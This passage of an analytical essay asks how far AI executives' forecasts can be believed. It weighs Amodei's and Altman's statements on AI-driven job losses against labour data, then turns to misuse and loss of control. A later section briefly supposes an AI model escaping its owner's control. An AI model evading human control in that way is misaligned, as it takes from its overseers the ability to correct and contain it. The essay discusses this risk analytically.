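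A forecast of job losses can cause some of the losses it predicts. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. He said he wanted to make the government and other AI companies prepare. Axios had talked to scores of chief executives and reported that every one was trying to work out when AI could replace staff. Two days later, Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025) noted that chief executives were listening to such forecasts, and that some companies had already had to backtrack.

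Anthropic had released a new model the week before and sold its models to these employers. Amodei could benefit from making the forecast even if mass unemployment was unlikely, so the forecast belongs near the bottom row of the table. On its own, it should have changed a reader's estimate of the probability of mass unemployment by a few percentage points at most.

Anthropic's conduct counts somewhat in Amodei's favour. A year later, when he published his policy essay, the company recommended government responses to unemployment rates of about 5%, 10% and an unprecedented level. Someone who had invented the danger to launch a product would hardly have needed to do this. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic always tries to help customers do more with the staff they have, a claim outsiders cannot easily check.

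The insider evidence is unusually good because Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, publicly contradicted his boss about the near future. Lichtenberg reports McCrory's explanation that there is no job on the Labor Department's list of occupations in which Claude handles every task, and that people who know their field get better results from it. His findings suited a company facing a hostile public, but he also published the less comforting data on young workers. Outside researchers largely agree with him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, cites the Yale Budget Lab, which found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations or in how long people in exposed jobs stay unemployed. Technology companies had laid off more than 115,000 people by late May 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025, but that figure covers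 only one industry.

Amodei's position changed more with his audience than with the data. Unemployment barely moved between his reassuring remarks to bankers in May 2026 and his renewed warning in a June essay. Economists connect the reassurance with the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. In a footnote to the June essay, Amodei wrote that the pace of AI might overwhelm this effect.

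Altman made his retraction in late May 2026, saying he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then. He was speaking virtually to the head of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia at the bank's conference. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026) lists the bank among companies that had said AI was replacing some of their jobs, so his hosts had reason to welcome a calmer forecast. OpenAI was about to file for a share sale. Altman also contrasted himself with "some of the companies in our space", which he said talked about a jobs apocalypse. His admission did him little harm because his mistake was to have been too pessimistic, so it was not much of a statement against interest.

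He cited no employment figures. His main evidence was that he had let an AI answer his messages, found that people cared about dealing with a person, and gone back to answering some himself. The labour statistics support his conclusion independently of what he said, and they are the reason to believe it.

Altman also retracted less than he seemed to. According to Rogelberg, he said in 2025 that "a lot of jobs will go away" but that people had always been good at finding new things to do. In his interview with the bank's head, he said job losses "still may" come.

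A paper from the Carnegie Endowment reduces the dispute over AI and jobs to two questions: when AI will do many tasks reliably, and how strongly and quickly the economy will create new jobs. Altman's reasons then changed. In May he stressed the human part of work, which he thought AI could not replace. By August, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*, he was blaming the economy's "inertia", because people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. These explanations lead to very different forecasts, since many jobs are safe if customers want to deal with people, but will only be lost later if employers are merely slow.

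### Jobs, misuse and loss of control

A developer's record on one kind of risk is a poor guide to its statements about another, because its incentives are different. On jobs, it can gain from warnings, because employers buy AI partly to save labour, and from reassurance, because workers and voters want to hear that they will keep their jobs. Anyone can check the forecasts against public statistics, so the executives' words should count for little.

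Misuse means using AI to do harm, for example by attacking computer systems or making biological weapons. A real attack would hurt developers, since it could bring lawsuits and restrictions. But when a company warns that its model is dangerously good at hacking, it also tells security firms that the model is very good at their work. Outside tests can largely establish how well a model hacks, as the AI Security Institute's tests did for Mythos. They are less conclusive for biological weapons, because nobody can safely run the whole experiment. Anthropic's decision to give up general sales of Mythos, at least for a time, was also informative.

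Customers have no use for a model that escapes its owner's control, and executives would suffer in any resulting disaster too. Developers' interests are therefore closer to the public's on this risk than on jobs, and Crawford and Sobel's theory implies that their warnings about it can be more informative. Their interests diverge from the public's over speed, because a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals. So there is more reason to believe a developer's warning that the danger is real than its assurance that it can manage the danger while continuing to build. Outsiders are least able to check claims about this risk, because the models that most worry employees are unreleased.

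Executives may also be sincere without knowing how large the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that estimates of the probability of such a disaster aren't meaningful, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. This goes too far, since people can have good reasons to think a new danger is large or small. But Amodei's estimate of 25% is better evidence that he is seriously worried than that the chance is 25% and not 5%.

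The tests that Amodei proposed in June 2026 would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A rich company could afford them more easily than a small rival, so his support is less of a sacrifice for Anthropic than it might seem. Still, the government could block Anthropic's own models, and inviting that is riskier for the company than inviting a tax that Congress was unlikely to pass.

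In August 2026 Altman complained that people building AI kept talking about a 25% chance of destroying the world, which he thought made it seem "really scary". Other executives may respond by no longer giving such numbers. If they do, readers can check whether a new test result or safety method justifies the change. If none does, readers have no reason to revise their own estimates.
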